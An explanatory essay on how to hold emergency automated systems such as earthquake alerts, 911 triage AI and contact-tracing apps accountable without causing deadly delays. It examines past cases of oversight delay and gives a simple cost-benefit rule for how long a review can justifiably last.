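# Keeping emergency automated systems accountable without slowing crisis response

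## What emergency automated systems do and what accountability requires

Emergency automated systems are computer programs that make or strongly shape decisions during a disaster, epidemic or other crisis. Governments, aid agencies and companies use them to warn people of earthquakes and floods, sort emergency calls, release relief money, map damage and choose who receives aid. Some follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "if the river passes five metres, send the alert". Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples.

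These programs make mistakes that can hurt people, which is a reason to have someone independent check them. But a review can take weeks or months, and in an emergency people may die while they wait for the result. Skipping the review is also risky, because a faulty system can reach a million people before anyone notices the fault. One proposal combines oversight boards with continuous monitoring. The boards would include operators, independent experts, regulators and the people affected. Continuous monitoring means regularly measuring a system's errors during use, with a named person required to act on the results. It is still an open question whether this combination can hold such systems to account without causing deaths through delay.

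### How long there is to act

The word "emergency" covers very different amounts of time, and what oversight can do depends heavily on which amount applies.

Earthquake early-warning systems have only seconds to send an alert. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in northern California on 24 June 2026, ShakeAlert, the early-warning system operated by the US Geological Survey (USGS), sent notifications to well over a million people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). An earthquake sends out a fast P-wave, which travels through rock at about 3.7 miles per second and rarely causes strong shaking. A slower S-wave follows and does the damage. ShakeAlert's sensors detect the P-wave, software estimates the earthquake's size and location, and phones sound before the S-wave arrives, except close to the epicentre,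 where the shaking usually comes first. For a magnitude 5.7 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, ShakeAlert (2024) logged its first message 16.3 seconds after the ground began to move. That is too little time to consult a reviewer, so human judgement has to go into designing the system beforehand or studying its record afterwards.

Emergency calls and public warnings leave only minutes to act. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls to 911, the American emergency number, in 2023, and EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes more than two years of such use. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that were only evaluating AI, so the share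 that rely on it during calls is presumably much smaller.

Having a person activate an alarm does not guarantee that anyone checks whether it is needed. On the evening of 29 November 2026, tsunami sirens sounded along the coast of Washington State after an earthquake off Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The National Weather Service had issued a warning for the Alaskan area but none for Washington. Staff at the state's emergency management agency, not an automated system, set off the sirens after seeing the warning but "before fully understanding" it, a spokesperson said in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). The staff probably had more time than they used. In the state's own modelling of a much larger earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska, the first waves take more than three hours to reach several coastal communities.

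Officials using flood forecasts, storm forecasts or damage maps have hours to days to check them. With a day, an official can compare a forecast with a second model or phone someone who lives beside the river. According to Google's own account, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), its models forecast river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. Aid agencies can tie funds to such forecasts through a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that releases the money, such as a typhoon forecast passing a set threshold. After a disaster, software can map damage from satellite and drone images within hours. *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and Hurricane Ian in 2022 as cases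 where such maps helped direct aid to the hardest-hit areas.

Contact tracing (finding the people whom an infected person may have exposed) and aid targeting run over weeks, which leaves time to argue about the methods used. SAPEA, a consortium of European science academies that advises the European Commission, describes in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) a comparison of two ways to rank Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability. Researchers applied INFORM, an index whose designers chose the indicators from theory, and a statistical method that derives the pattern from the data. Both used the same datasets, but many communes that ranked as most vulnerable on one ranked as least vulnerable on the other. An agency that used such a ranking to direct aid would therefore help different people depending on which method it chose, and no direct measurement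 of vulnerability exists to settle which ranking is right.

### What accountability means

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the common one, which can include openness, fairness or good management. Researchers still apply Bovens's definition to AI, as Poudyal (2026) does in *Stress-testing university AI governance*.

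The last condition Bovens sets requires only that the actor could face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Without that possibility, the actor is just providing information. Publishing data is not enough for accountability either, since the data may never reach a body responsible for scrutinising it.

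A false earthquake alert illustrates the parts of accountability. On 4 December 2025, people hundreds of miles from Dayton, Nevada, received phone alerts with instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy because of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake. There was no earthquake. The actor in this case is the USGS, and the forum is a group of California lawmakers. Eight days after the alert, Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the lawmakers were demanding more information.

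The public event summary from ShakeAlert (2025) gives the time of the first message and the magnitude estimate, but lists the true location, depth and accuracy as "not available", presumably because there was no earthquake to compare with the alert. The software had raised the alarm in seconds, but a fuller public explanation came 40 days later, on 13 January 2026, in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). It attributed the error to a combination of issues involving data from five seismometers and called the analysis preliminary. USGS is a federal agency, so Congress can respond to such errors by summoning its officials and changing its budget.

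The same case is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. The USGS generated the alert, but the federal wireless alert system, the MyShake app and the makers of phone operating systems delivered it. Seattle had a more basic problem, because residents had no reason to ask how the software worked when the fire department had not told the public about it.

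### Checks before, during and after use

Bovens defines accountability as taking place after the fact. Rules, orders and permissions that steer conduct in advance are forms of control, a broader category. By this definition, a board representing several groups that gives its opinion before launch and has no further power is a form of consultation. It becomes an accountability forum if the operator must later explain to it what happened and may face consequences.

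Checks before use include testing and formal approval. The European Union's AI Act classes software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, police and firefighters as high-risk. Providers must put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before placing them on the market. SAPEA notes that general disaster-warning tools are not on the high-risk list unless they directly affect dispatch, and that most tools in humanitarian and civil-protection work had not had a conformity assessment as of late 2025.

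During use, the main choice is how closely a person controls each action. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, nothing happens until a person approves it. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the software acts within set limits while a supervisor watches and can override it. Such supervision helps little when the action takes seconds. The USGS removed the phantom Nevada earthquake from its website within moments, but phones had already buzzed. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much human control suits which crisis task.

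Checks after use cover explanation, judgement and redress, meaning correction or compensation for people wronged by the system's use. Bovens points out that actors who expect to be questioned later often adjust their conduct beforehand, so a review that comes too late to change one alert may still improve the next.

### False alarms, misses and unfamiliar data

A false alarm is a warning or action with no matching event, like the Nevada alert. A miss is an event with no warning or action, as when Google's phone alerts failed to give most people an urgent warning of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey.

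Some alerts correctly detect an event but misjudge its size. On 24 August 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin in south-west China, and five seconds later the Institute of Care-Life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, announced a magnitude of 7.7, which would have meant roughly 30,000 times as much energy. The overestimate was enough to cause panic. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, so two more seconds of data would have removed most of the error.

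Moving an alert threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. ShakeAlert's lowest threshold for delivering alerts is "weak" shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, which measures an earthquake's effects at a given place. Robert de Groot, a USGS scientist, told ABC7 San Francisco that alerting at low levels gives people near the epicentre more time to react, but also widens the area where people receive an alert and feel nothing. Reducing both errors at once requires better sensors, better models or more time.

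A count of false alarms is, by itself, little evidence of whether a system warns too often. Suppose a warning costs *C* whether or not the event comes, and prevents a loss *L* if it does. If the chance of the event is *p*, warning is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is 50 times the cost, the operator should warn at any chance above 2%. Close to that threshold, about 49 warnings in 50 would be false, but sending them would still be the right policy.

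In this sum, *C* is easy to set too low. In Washington, the false sirens brought reports of gridlock and minor collisions, and Matt Lessnau, a city councillor in Ilwaco, worried that residents would not trust the next siren. If people stop responding, each later warning prevents less harm, and *C* for the false warning should include that loss.

Estimating *p* is harder in disasters than in most uses of machine learning. A model learns from past examples and does best on cases that resemble them. Severe disasters are rare, so there are few examples, and climate change and land use alter the patterns over time. The response to a crisis can also alter the data. SAPEA adds that a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology or fewer sensors. Current models can be overconfident when new data differ from their training data, so an operator may see a high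 confidence score even when the prediction is unreliable.

Machine-learning forecasts now beat conventional weather models on many measures, and SAPEA reports advances in predicting "grey swan" tropical cyclones, which are rare but partly predictable. It also recommends combining machine-learning forecasts with traditional models, which are often better at predicting events unlike past ones.

### Three positions

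People who run very fast systems tend to favour acting first and reviewing later. After the Yibin alert, the Institute of Care-Life apologised and promised to investigate, but it also argued that some deviation is inevitable because the software has to produce its estimate before the earthquake has finished (Global Times, *False alarm*, 2026). De Groot defends alerts that reach people who feel no shaking as good practice for a major earthquake. The argument for acting first is most persuasive when a mistaken action does little harm and ends quickly. Someone who crouches under a table unnecessarily loses a minute, but a family that a program wrongly leaves off an aid list may go without food, and a review months later would come too late to prevent that.

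Others hold that no one should use a system on the public until safeguards are in place. In Seattle, a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias related to accents, disabilities and race, but the department went ahead in 2023 without addressing that risk. Experts have since called for the city to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). SAPEA reports a similar concern in humanitarian work, that vulnerable communities could become unwitting test subjects for unproven tools. The worry about bias has precedent in a widely used American healthcare algorithm, cited by Yuan and colleagues, that systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. The usual reply is that suspending the software would also harm people if it was helping, but it is hard to know whether it was without an evaluation.

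The third position is that most of the conflict disappears if people do the slow work before the crisis. SAPEA, which also endorses strict safeguards, argues that the thresholds for action, the order of priority among people in need and the weights given to different losses should be settled in advance, and should stay the same whether the forecast comes from AI, a statistical model or an expert. An operator who follows a rule agreed in calm conditions can act at once and still justify it later, even if the forecast turns out wrong. SAPEA cites the trial of scientists after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as a warning of the legal risk when nobody has separated an uncertain forecast from the decision about how to act on it. Preparation cannot easily cover a crisis that nobody foresaw, for which there may be neither an agreed threshold nor data to test one on.

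## Whether oversight caused past delays in disaster technology

People who want to act first and review later, and those who want the review done before a crisis, both assume that oversight takes time nobody can spare during an emergency. It is hard to tell from outside how much time oversight has actually taken, because a system that arrives four months late looks the same whether engineers, buyers or regulators delayed it.

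### Splitting a delay into parts

One way to find out whether oversight caused past delays is to collect the dates for each system and sort the days into five groups: building and testing the system, getting permission to use it, buying it, rolling it out, and noticing that it has failed. The last group runs from the first sign of a fault until someone with the power to fix it acts. Researchers can then ask which of these days oversight caused.

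Regulatory review delays a system only if the system is finished before permission arrives. If engineers finish on day *B* and permission arrives on day *P*, the delay is *P* − *B* days, or zero if permission arrives first. A 30-day review causes no delay if it begins 40 days before the software is ready, but it causes a 30-day delay if the developer applies only when the software is finished.

This subtraction can be wrong in both directions. A rule may discourage people from building anything, and that lost time doesn't show up as waiting. Too little oversight can also cause delays if a faulty system stays in use because nobody is responsible for checking it. It is therefore often safer to give a range of days than a single figure.

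"Oversight" here includes prior approval, which Bovens would class as control, and checks that have little to do with safety, such as competitive bidding rules.

### The first American COVID-19 test

This case involves a laboratory test rather than software, but its dates are unusually complete, and an emergency automated system would also be authorised, distributed and monitored for faults. Most of the dates come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an audit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products.

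The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, began discussing a test on 9 January 2020. The CDC could not show that its test worked until it had a sample from a patient, and it confirmed the first American case only on 20 January. The CDC completed its submission on 3 February, after 25 days of development, and the FDA authorised the test the next day.

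The problems started after authorisation. The CDC made the test available to 115 laboratories. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported a problem with N3, one of the test's four components, and two days later 26 had. The FDA eventually sent an official to the CDC's laboratories, and the official concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault.

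The first fix came on 26 February, 16 days after the first reports, when the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out N3 if it was the only component causing problems. The next day a CDC contractor began distributing hundreds of replacement tests, and more than a million followed in the first week of March. Any change to the test needed the FDA's agreement, but the CDC did not begin considering contingency plans until 15 February, so at most 11 of the 16 days could have been spent waiting for permission. The true number is probably much smaller, because the FDA agreed after the CDC had supplied data showing that the test worked without N3, and an FDA official told the auditors that reviewers were on standby through the weekends.

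A lack of oversight seems to have caused more delay. The FDA dealt with the developer of a test and had no regular contact with the laboratories using it. It assumed that dozens of them were testing patients. After media reports suggested otherwise, it asked the CDC, and on 21 February it learned that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The CDC still assured the FDA that those seven, plus the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta, were meeting the country's needs. By then the FDA had known about the fault for 11 days, but it had not known how little testing was being done. A daily count of laboratories able to report results would probably have revealed the problem within the first few days.

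The main charge against the FDA, made by Gibbs and Javitt in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, is that its rules blocked laboratories that were ready to offer their own tests. The CDC's test was the only one authorised in the country until 29 February. On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests without authorisation, but the FDA refused. On 29 February the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could start testing once they had validated a test and notified the agency, and submit the full application later.

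Gibbs and Javitt add that the FDA did not require laboratories to get authorisation for their own tests during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and that until 29 February 2020 it had published no instructions on what an application for a test of the new virus should contain. They are lawyers who represent test makers, and they base much of their account on confidential work for clients, so readers cannot check all of it. But the dates of the request and the refusal are public.

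The FDA's reply is that other developers could not have obtained authorisation anyway, because they lacked the patient samples needed to validate a test. In mid-February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the agency learned that this shortage was preventing developers from applying. Some samples became available later that month, but only to certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus, and most others had limited access until mid- to late March. In a later survey, 173 of 226 developers who had tried to get validation material called it challenging or somewhat challenging. (The auditors warn that the survey speaks only for those who answered it.)

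How much the shortage mattered depended partly on the rules, since the FDA decided how many patient samples an application needed. On 29 February it said it would accept applications with fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, which are human specimens to which a laboratory has added viral material. It later authorised 59 tests on that basis. If it had accepted contrived samples at the start of the month, some developers could have applied earlier, but with less certainty about how well their tests worked. Others would still have had to wait, because the viral material for making contrived samples was also scarce. The auditors also found that many laboratories did not know they were allowed to apply. The FDA could have avoided that delay by communicating better, without lowering any standard.

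The best evidence of how many laboratories the rule held back is how soon they notified the FDA that they would begin testing once it changed. Seven did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May, so a few were nearly ready and most were not. Seven is a small number, but only seven public health laboratories were using the CDC's test on 21 February. A laboratory that was ready when the association wrote its letter lost about five days, and one that was ready on 4 February, if there was one, lost 25. The relaxed policy increased the supply of tests early in the pandemic, according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, but it also left unreviewed tests in use.

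The need for permission more clearly stopped useful work in Seattle in May 2020, when the FDA halted a research programme that tested samples people took at home. The state health department had approved the programme, which had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of undiagnosed cases, including in people without symptoms. The FDA halted it because of concerns about the risks of home collection. Gibbs and Javitt report that the programme had applied for authorisation several weeks earlier. The FDA may have been right to worry, but it had weeks to raise its concerns before stopping the tests.

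### The contact-tracing app for England and Wales

The British government took 201 days to go from its first workshop on a contact-tracing app to a public launch. About 14 of those days can be traced to government approval. Most of the rest went on building one app, finding that it did not work well enough on iPhones, and building another.

The idea came from epidemiologists at Oxford, who had estimated that about half of all infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time, so human tracers would usually reach contacts too late. Fraser (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*, told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that his group developed the concept on 3 March 2020. Each phone would use Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby, and would alert its owner if the owner of one of those phones fell ill. Gould (2025), who ran NHSX, the unit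 in charge of technology policy for the National Health Service (NHS), gave the inquiry the government's timeline in *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*. He chaired a workshop on the idea on 7 March.

Two days later Gould sent the health secretary a plan, and Fraser recalls that test versions existed within two weeks. The app did not reach the public until early May because the team still had to, among other things, make it judge distance from the strength of a Bluetooth signal and decide which contacts were risky enough to justify an alert. Neither Gould nor the second app's manager attributes any delay to the app's ethics board, which began meeting in April.

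The trial opened on the Isle of Wight, off England's south coast, on 4 or 5 May (witnesses give different dates). More than 54,000 people there downloaded the app. By 28 May, 1,524 had reported symptoms through it and 1,188 had received an alert. Infections on the island fell sharply, but Gould says it "remains impossible to know" whether the app, the attention around the trial or something else caused the fall.

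A trial like this was badly suited to revealing that the app missed most contacts on Apple phones. Gould describes it as a test of how people would use the app, with controlled tests left to check whether the technology worked. When an app misses a contact, neither person finds out, so nobody complains. *Government shifts to Google-Apple model for delayed contact-tracing app* (Buchan, 2020) reports that repeated field tests after the trial showed that the app did not integrate well with Apple's operating system, and that it had picked up only 4% of contacts on Apple phones.

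By then there was an alternative to the first app's "centralised" design, in which phones would upload their contact records to a government server, where analysts could also use them to study the epidemic. On 10 April Google and Apple had announced a framework for "decentralised" apps, which keep the records on the phone. NHSX set up a team on 6 May to build a version on that framework, and received the framework on 9 May. On 15 June Gould and Simon Thompson, who managed the second app, advised the health secretary to switch, and he agreed on 18 June.

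Oversight does not seem to have driven this decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, did write to Gould on 5 June about unresolved privacy concerns over the first app, according to *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025). But Gould says privacy mattered less than technical performance in the choice between the two designs. The UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* also gave technical reasons, and acknowledged that the Google and Apple framework could not yet estimate distance as required. Both accounts come from people with a motive to present the change as an engineering decision. Still, the 4% figure would have been reason enough to drop the first design, even without a regulator. If that app had worked on iPhones, the commissioner's objections might well have delayed it, though there is no way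 to tell by how much.

Two private companies, Apple and Google, had more influence over the timetable than any public overseer. The health secretary complained that the app would not work because Apple would not change its system. Google and Apple offered their framework only on certain conditions and decided which older phones could run it. These decisions were a form of permission, but the companies did not have to justify them to any British forum.

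A stronger overseer might even have saved time. Carly Kind and Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, wrote on the day of the switch that many of the problems had been foreseeable. *Turn it off and on again* (Kind and Parker, 2020) supported the delay and argued that the government had committed to one approach too early and that the ethics board lacked the power to rule on whether the app was effective. A body with that power could have pressed for the switch in May. That would have saved at most the 40 days between the arrival of the framework and the decision, and probably less, since a team was already building the second version during those weeks.

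Building the second app took about eight weeks of the remaining 98 days. Trials then began on the Isle of Wight, among NHS volunteers and in the London borough of Newham, as described in the University of Oxford's *Latest version of COVID-19 contact tracing app ready for testing* (2020). They took roughly four weeks. Thompson wanted a test in a more diverse population than the island's, so at least part of this testing was the team's own choice. The app was ready about two weeks before its launch on 24 September, a delay Thompson attributes to "Government approval processes".

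Those two weeks are the clearest delay that oversight caused in this case, and they are about 7% of the total. Thompson does not itemise the approvals, and a manager has some reason to blame a wait on somebody else. But two weeks may also be an underestimate. The project had its own team for legal, ethical, accessibility and clinical approval, which had the final say on releasing any feature, and some of its work may have delayed the developers earlier in the summer. The approval team did not stop the app from changing quickly after launch, when it received seven updates in the first 18 days.

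The length of a delay also depends on the date it is measured from. Medical Xpress' *Britain finally launches virus app in England and Wales* (2020) reports that the app was four months behind schedule, measured against the original plan to launch in late May. That plan was made before field tests exposed the iPhone problem. For the next pandemic, Gould advises leaders not to promise unrealistic dates for new technology.

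### What the late launch cost

Kendall, one of the modellers who advised the project, estimates that the second app reduced cases by about 14% or 25% in its first three months, depending on the method. The central estimates for the first year are that it prevented 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 10,000 deaths. About 4,000 of the prevented deaths were in January and February 2021, before most people had been vaccinated.

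These figures are uncertain, partly because the app protected privacy by collecting so little data. The researchers had to infer its effect, for example by comparing areas with many users and areas with few. Such areas can differ in other ways that affect infection, such as how willing people are to stay at home. The estimates also depend on the method. In a separate pair that Thompson cites, each extra percentage point of users cut infections by 0.8% according to a model of the epidemic and by 2.3% according to a statistical comparison. The researchers who made the main estimates had also helped design the app, although they published the work in peer-reviewed journals.

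The harm from the whole delay can't be estimated by multiplying the monthly benefit by four, because the app that could have launched in late May missed most contacts on iPhones, and a public failure might have put people off its replacement. The two weeks of approvals, however, held up a working app. If the 10,000 averted deaths had been spread evenly over the year, two weeks would account for nearly 400. Two weeks of use in September would have directly prevented far fewer deaths than two weeks in January, but cases were rising when the app came out, and each infection prevented then would also have prevented the infections that followed from it. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 400, but this rough estimate is enough to justify asking whether the approvals could have run alongside the August trials.

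### Permission to fly drones

Drones are an obvious place to look for rules that delay disaster response, because they can photograph damage within minutes of arriving and aviation authorities control who may fly them. Some dates are available for two disasters, but the records are incomplete.

Drones were unregulated in Nepal when the earthquake struck on 25 April 2015, and relief agencies and media teams brought their own. myRepublica's *Now prior approval must for using drones* reports that the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal made prior approval mandatory on 6 May, after complaints about haphazard flying. The rule therefore cannot have delayed anyone in the first 11 days, when the search for survivors was most urgent. The problem for officials in those days was the lack of any rule. Yadav Koirala, a senior home ministry official, said that the drones "flew everywhere but offered no feedback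 to the government", according to The Kathmandu Post's *Armed with drones aid workers seek faster response to disasters* (2016).

After 6 May, the authority limited flying time to 15 minutes, and humanitarian teams also needed permission from the home ministry, according to the blog iRevolutions. Nepali Times' *Eye in the sky* reported that the authorities granted some 55 permits after the earthquake and refused about as many. A refusal rate of about half suggests that the rule stopped some useful flights during the later relief work, but nobody can say how many days of delay it caused without the dates of applications and decisions. The 15-minute limit reduced how much ground a team could map per flight, which would not show up as delay.

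The United States already had drone rules when Hurricane Harvey reached Texas on 25 August 2017. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted flights over Houston and several other areas, and warned that unauthorised drones could interfere with rescuers and that their operators could face "significant fines", Unmanned Aerial reported. By the morning of 31 August, the FAA had issued 43 authorisations, including eight to a railway company surveying its line and five to oil or energy companies checking their facilities, according to Unmanned Airspace (2017). The FAA later put the total at 127.

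Critics thought this far too few. A commentary in Fortune (2017) pointed out that the country had more than 40,000 licensed commercial drone pilots, and argued that they could have helped with rescues in minutes, not days, under a volunteer scheme like the one for amateur radio operators. The count of 43 in six days is not enough to establish that the FAA delayed help, because it does not include how many pilots applied or how long each one waited. Some may have received an answer within the hour. The FAA would not have caused every wait, either. Under the special process in its *Hurricane Toolkit*, a pilot must have the support of the on-scene commander before applying, and a commander in the middle of a flood may be slow to reply. It is plausible that the need for permission slowed help during Harvey, but this has not been demonstrated.

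### Buying the system

The longest periods in these cases are for replacing and buying software. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US disaster agency, runs its disaster response through a crisis management system with about 28,000 users. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes a December 2025 FEMA document, which estimated that rebuilding parts of the system would take 24 to 36 months and cost between $16 million and $25 million. This is a forecast, so it does not measure time lost to purchasing rules, but it helps explain why FEMA did not want to start again.

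FEMA instead chose a cloud service from Juvare, its existing supplier. FEMA's *Justification and Approval Crisis Management System SaaS* records an award without open competition on 13 May 2026. That was 134 days after the forecast award date of 30 December 2025 listed in HigherGov's *FEMA Crisis Management System Software as a Service*. The transition should take another 180 days, according to Govly's *Sole Source Procurement of Unified Command Platform CMS SaaS for FEMA* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks government contracts. Even without competition, the delay and the transition together would take about ten months.

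In an earlier purchase, FEMA issued a contract for the same company's software on 3 September 2020, and a formal protest against the award reached the Government Accountability Office on 23 October. FEMA agreed to research the market again. On 7 May 2021, 196 days after the protest, it announced a temporary contract with the same supplier to keep the system running while it organised a competition. A new supplier might need a security authorisation, which FEMA (2021) said "generally takes six to twelve months", and the old and new systems would have to run side by side until it was granted.

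The protest was accountability in Bovens's sense, with a real consequence for the agency. It was also slow, and the agency still had the same supplier in 2026. No emergency manager had to work without the software, because the old system stayed in use throughout. At most, they may have missed the chance of a better one. A long security review also favours the existing supplier, because an agency that needs a system this year cannot wait for a newcomer to be approved.

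Procurement may hold back more emergency technology than safety review does. Daftari cites a study in which the research organisation RAND counted 1,179 AI products with possible uses in emergency management and identified funding, staffing, technical capacity and procurement as significant barriers to adoption. Such purchases take too long to complete during a hurricane, or even during the first wave of a pandemic.

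### How far a few cases can go

The table sets out the days by stage. A dash means that there is no dated evidence for that stage.

| Case | Building and testing | Getting permission | Buying and rolling out | Noticing and fixing failure | Delay that oversight caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's COVID-19 test, 2020 | 25 days | 1 day | Under a week to reach laboratories | 16 days | 1 day before launch, then 0 to 11 during the repair |
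| Other US laboratories' tests, 2020 | Most short of samples until mid- to late March | About 5 to 25 days for a laboratory that was ready | – | – | About 5 to 25 days for a few laboratories, little for most |
| App for England and Wales, 2020 | About 59 days for the first design, 84 for the second | About 14 days | Over 12 million downloads in four days | About 44 days | About 14 days, possibly more |
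| Drones after Nepal's earthquake, 2015 | – | No rule for 11 days, then about half of applications refused | – | – | None at first, unknown later |
| Drones after Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | – | 43 authorisations within six days | – | – | Unknown |
| FEMA's crisis system, 2020–21 | – | 6 to 12 months for a new supplier (estimate) | 196 days from protest to temporary contract | – | Months of purchasing, with the old system still running |
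| FEMA's crisis system, 2025–26 | 24 to 36 months for a rebuild (estimate, not carried out) | – | Award 134 days later than forecast, then 180 days to move (planned) | – | Unknown |

These cases are hand-picked. Auditors, lawyers and a public inquiry studied the test and the app because both had gone publicly wrong, so those two projects probably had more technical failures than a typical project. Projects that passed smoothly through a quick review would leave little record, and so would projects that people abandoned after learning how long review would take. The abandoned projects are the most likely to support the complaint that oversight causes delays. The cases also come mostly from two wealthy countries with large regulators.

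A small selection of cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Oversight is not always the main cause of delay, because the CDC's test failed after a one-day review and the first app failed on iPhones. But oversight does sometimes hold up help, since the Seattle programme stopped on the FDA's orders and a finished app waited two weeks for the government. The selection can't be used to estimate what share of all delay comes from waiting for permission, and the 7% for the app applies only to that app.

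The cases also concern how long a system took to become available or, once available, to work properly, so they provide little evidence about the effects of checking each action, such as having a person approve every earthquake alert.

Calculating how often oversight caused delays would require a full set of applications, including refusals, with the dates when each applicant was otherwise ready, applied and got an answer. Regulators already have the last two dates. If the FAA published them for every drone request during Harvey, that would settle the argument about whether licensed pilots waited minutes or days. The first date is harder to get because only the applicant knows it and most applicants have a reason to report an early one, but a regulator could ask for it on the form.

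## How much checking the available time allows

Even a complete set of dates would show only how long past reviews took. How long they should have taken depends on what they were likely to catch and on what people lost while they waited.

### A limit on review time

Suppose a system is ready to use and a review would hold it back. Let *b* be the average benefit that people lose for each day of waiting, *q* the chance that the system has a serious fault, *d* the share of such faults that the review catches, and *H* the harm that a fault does before anyone finds it. A review of *t* days costs *b* × *t*. On average it prevents *q* × *d* × *H*, since it only helps if there is a fault and the reviewers catch it. The cost and the saving are equal when

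*t* = *q* × *d* × *H* / *b*

and a longer review costs more than it saves.

In an example with invented figures, the system has a 20% chance of a serious fault, the review catches half of such faults, an uncaught fault kills 200 people, and each day of waiting leads to 10 deaths. The review then prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 20 deaths on average, so it justifies a delay of at most 20 / 10 = 2 days.

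A two-day review prevents as many deaths as the delay causes, but the best length is usually shorter, because reviewers tend to find the obvious faults first. Suppose they catch 40% of serious faults on the first day and another 10% on the second. The first day prevents 16 deaths, while the delay causes 10. The second day prevents only 4 and the delay causes another 10, so the reviewers should stop after one day.

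The rule also applies to past decisions. If the two weeks of approvals for the contact-tracing app in England and Wales led to roughly 400 deaths, the approvals would have had to prevent that many deaths on average to justify the delay.

### Epidemics, small releases and monitoring

In an epidemic, *b* grows. If it starts at 10 lives a day and doubles every three days, as cases do, the total loss reaches 20 lives after about 1.6 days instead of 2. That still understates the loss if *b* counts only the people infected during the wait, because they go on to infect others. If a system would slow the doubling of cases from every three days to every six, each day of delay in using it leaves about 12% more cases on every later day, for as long as the growth lasts. The percentage is the same whether the delay comes in the first week or the fifth, so a low case count doesn't by itself make a delay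 for review harmless.

A growing epidemic also makes faults more harmful, since a test that wrongly clears infected people does more damage when more people are infected. If growth triples both *b* and *H*, the limit stays at two days. Growth justifies a shorter review only if the harm from waiting rises faster than the harm from a fault. That is likely when someone would spot the fault within days of release.

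Another option is to release the system to a tenth of its users while the review continues. If benefit and harm both scale with the number of users, this doesn't change the limit on how long the review can last. Each day of waiting leads to 9 deaths instead of 10, but the review can prevent only 90% of the harm, because the early users are already exposed to any fault.

A small release helps mainly because real use can expose faults that reviewers would miss on paper. If it raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, the limit rises from 2 days to 3.2. The release helps only if somebody measures the right thing, which the Isle of Wight trial of the first contact-tracing app failed to do. A contact-tracing app works only when both people have it, so releasing it to everyone in one town is better than releasing it to a random tenth of the country, which would cover about 1% of contacts.

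Monitoring lowers *H*. A fault that causes 10 deaths a day causes 200 if it goes unnoticed for 20 days. If monitoring finds it in 5 days, it causes 50, and the limit on review falls to half a day. An operator with good monitoring therefore has a fair case for a shorter review, provided someone can and will stop the system. Monitoring helps much less with harms that happen all at once, such as those from a false evacuation order.

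### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up lives without regard to whose they are. A system could save 100 people but cause 20 others to die, all of them callers whose language the software handles badly. This risk is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including one of a cardiac-arrest detector already in use, where language barriers were among the common reasons for misses. Working out the limit separately for each group would partly address the problem. For a group that the system harms, *b* is negative, so an early release has no benefit to offset the risk.

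The sum also leaves out trust. *H* includes only what happens before someone finds the fault, but people who remember a public failure may refuse the next system, even if it works. Waiting can also damage trust if people learn that officials kept a useful tool from them.

The most serious practical problem is that nobody knows *q* for a new system. With the other invented figures unchanged, the limit is about five hours if *q* is 0.02 and five days if it is 0.5. Published tests are often little help. Of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, none of the 11 that developed a new prediction model tested it on independent data, such as calls from another dispatch centre. Guesses are also open to bias, because an operator who wants to launch has a reason to guess low and a critic has a reason to guess high.

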